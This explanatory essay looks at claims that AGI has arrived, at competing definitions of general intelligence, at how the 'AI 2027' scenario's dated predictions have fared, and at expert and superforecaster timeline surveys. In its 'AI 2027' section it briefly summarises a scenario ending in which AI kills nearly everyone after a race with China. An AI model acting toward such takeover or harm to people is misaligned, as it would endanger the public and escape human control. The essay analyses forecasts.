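Several researchers objected. Gary Marcus called the claims premature, according to the French article *Jensen Huang, PDG de Nvidia, déclare que « l'AGI est arrivée »*. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. That would be a good objection to the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but it is weaker under the charter's definition, since a machine could fail at a child's puzzle and still outperform adults at most paid work.

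Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, objected to the charter's standard because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. She also thinks that a high test score can't show that a machine has entered a new category of intelligence. Brockman had cited Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

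The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test of the charter. In the comparison Anthropic published in November, GPT-6 Astra, the model that supposedly opened the AGI era, scored about 21 percent, which means it matched professionals on roughly one freelance project in five.

Other researchers disagree about what the word "general" requires. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who announced the arrival of AGI in 2023, separates how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas reasons that a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word in any text, so people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. On his view, AGI arrived with the first models that could use language,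 and Astra is only a better one.

Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, sets a different standard. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do, whereas current models need most of the internet. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term, used Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. He also thought it lacked a creative spark. But a machine that could do whatever an experienced AI researcher asked of it, and faster, would meet many people's idea of human-level AI. His objection about creativity is stronger, although the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later makes it harder to maintain.

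### Whether the vision ends on arrival

AGI is more than a technical goal, since its early supporters never expected people to stop once they achieved it. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and he and others always thought that machines would continue past it to superintelligence. Masayoshi Son told Trump much the same at the White House in 2025.

The meaning of "AGI" may be shifting. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now use the term mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. One executive can therefore announce that AGI has arrived while another says it is still to come, even if they agree about what the models can do.

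Changing a goal is sometimes evasive, but not always. Moore revised his forecast before the chip industry's pace slowed, so people could test the new version. A company does something similar when it names its next goal in advance and explains how anyone would recognize it, but not when it redefines AGI after missing a date. The AI companies have done some of both. OpenAI gave a date for its next goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher, but no definition.

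The history of nuclear power suggests that an imaginary doesn't end when the machine arrives. American and South Korean visions of nuclear power lasted for decades after the reactors started, because they were about what kind of country the reactors would serve. The vision of AGI also includes a society with cures and abundance, which no software release can deliver by itself. People who hold that vision can therefore celebrate Astra even though nearly everything they promised is still to come.

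### "AI 2027" as forecast and vision

Some descriptions of a future society include dates. The best-known one about AGI is "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, often month by month, as it uses AI to automate its own research. By the end of 2027 its systems are far more intelligent than people. In one ending, the race with China continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and humans keep control, but a small committee gains enormous power.

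AI 2027 is a vision because it describes a social order, including who gives the AI its orders and who has no say. It recommends neither of its two endings, so most of it fits Jasanoff's wider definition, which includes futures to be resisted. The scenario was also meant to influence people, and Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

It is also a forecast, because some of its statements about 2025 and 2026 are specific enough to check.

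| Date in the scenario | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them | Broadly right |
| Mid-2025 | Coding agents score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software | Too high; the best published scores that summer were about 75 percent |
| Early 2026 | AI assistants speed up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms by 50 percent | Outsiders can't check the equivalent for real companies |
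| Late 2026 | The stock market has risen 30 percent during the year | Far too high as of early December |

The 2.5 percent score on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 fits the first prediction, that agents would be unreliable, well, though a general description is easier to get right than a number. The stock market prediction would have looked better in October 2026 than it did after stocks fell that autumn. On December 4 the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua. That was only about 4 percent higher than at the start of the year.

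The misses in the table all overestimate how much would happen and how soon. They don't discredit the whole scenario, since a story with dozens of dated events is bound to get some wrong. Several of its authors thought at the time that AGI would probably arrive later than 2027, and they presented the story as one plausible path. Readers can easily forget this because each event in a story needs a single date, while a forecast can spread its probability over many years.

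The same group now publishes estimates in a more conventional form. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's timelines have shortened slightly. One of its milestones is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is clever because it replaces an argument about intelligence with a choice that a manager could face.

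### The expert panel's forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave median dates for AGI of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates are more than twenty years after the events of "AI 2027", but much of the difference comes from the definition of AGI.

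The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

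The charter asks for "most" valuable work, whereas this definition requires success in every non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed nearly all programmers, accountants and translators but only average judges would fail. It could meet a strict reading of the charter only if it also did physical work, which the institute leaves out. Someone could therefore reasonably believe that AGI will arrive by 2030 in one sense and in 2050 in the other. (A footnote in the same post describes the milestone differently, as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work.)

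The medians also depend on a condition that news reports can easily omit. The typical expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree on AGI before 2100. The date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Given that assumption, the typical expert put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives a rough idea of the chances without it:

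| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |

Multiplying medians from different questions is only approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Still, an expert who gave the median answer to both would put the date by which AGI is more likely than not somewhat later than 2050.

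Superforecasters have often been too cautious about AI. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while experts gave it 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The experts' probability was 3.7 times as high, which is a reason to trust them somewhat more about AI and mathematics, but only a small one, because both groups considered the result unlikely and it is a single event.

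*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved about a year later. An early success doesn't refute the estimate, but few people who expected a proof in 2026 would have given a 60 percent chance by 2040.

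The panel has also underestimated progress in software. In spring 2026, its members predicted the length of the tasks AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

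Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had the previous summer. They answered the latest survey in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they may well predict earlier dates next time. But mathematics and software are unusually favorable fields for AI because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. The panel's slow forecasts for those fields don't show that it is equally wrong about judges, managers or teachers.

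"AI 2027" has so far tended to overestimate AI progress, while the panel has tended to underestimate it. The scenario's hardest test is its March 2027 deadline for OpenBrain to have an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The panel's median can't be proved wrong as soon, but the panel has made enough short-term predictions for readers to judge its forecasters long before 2050.
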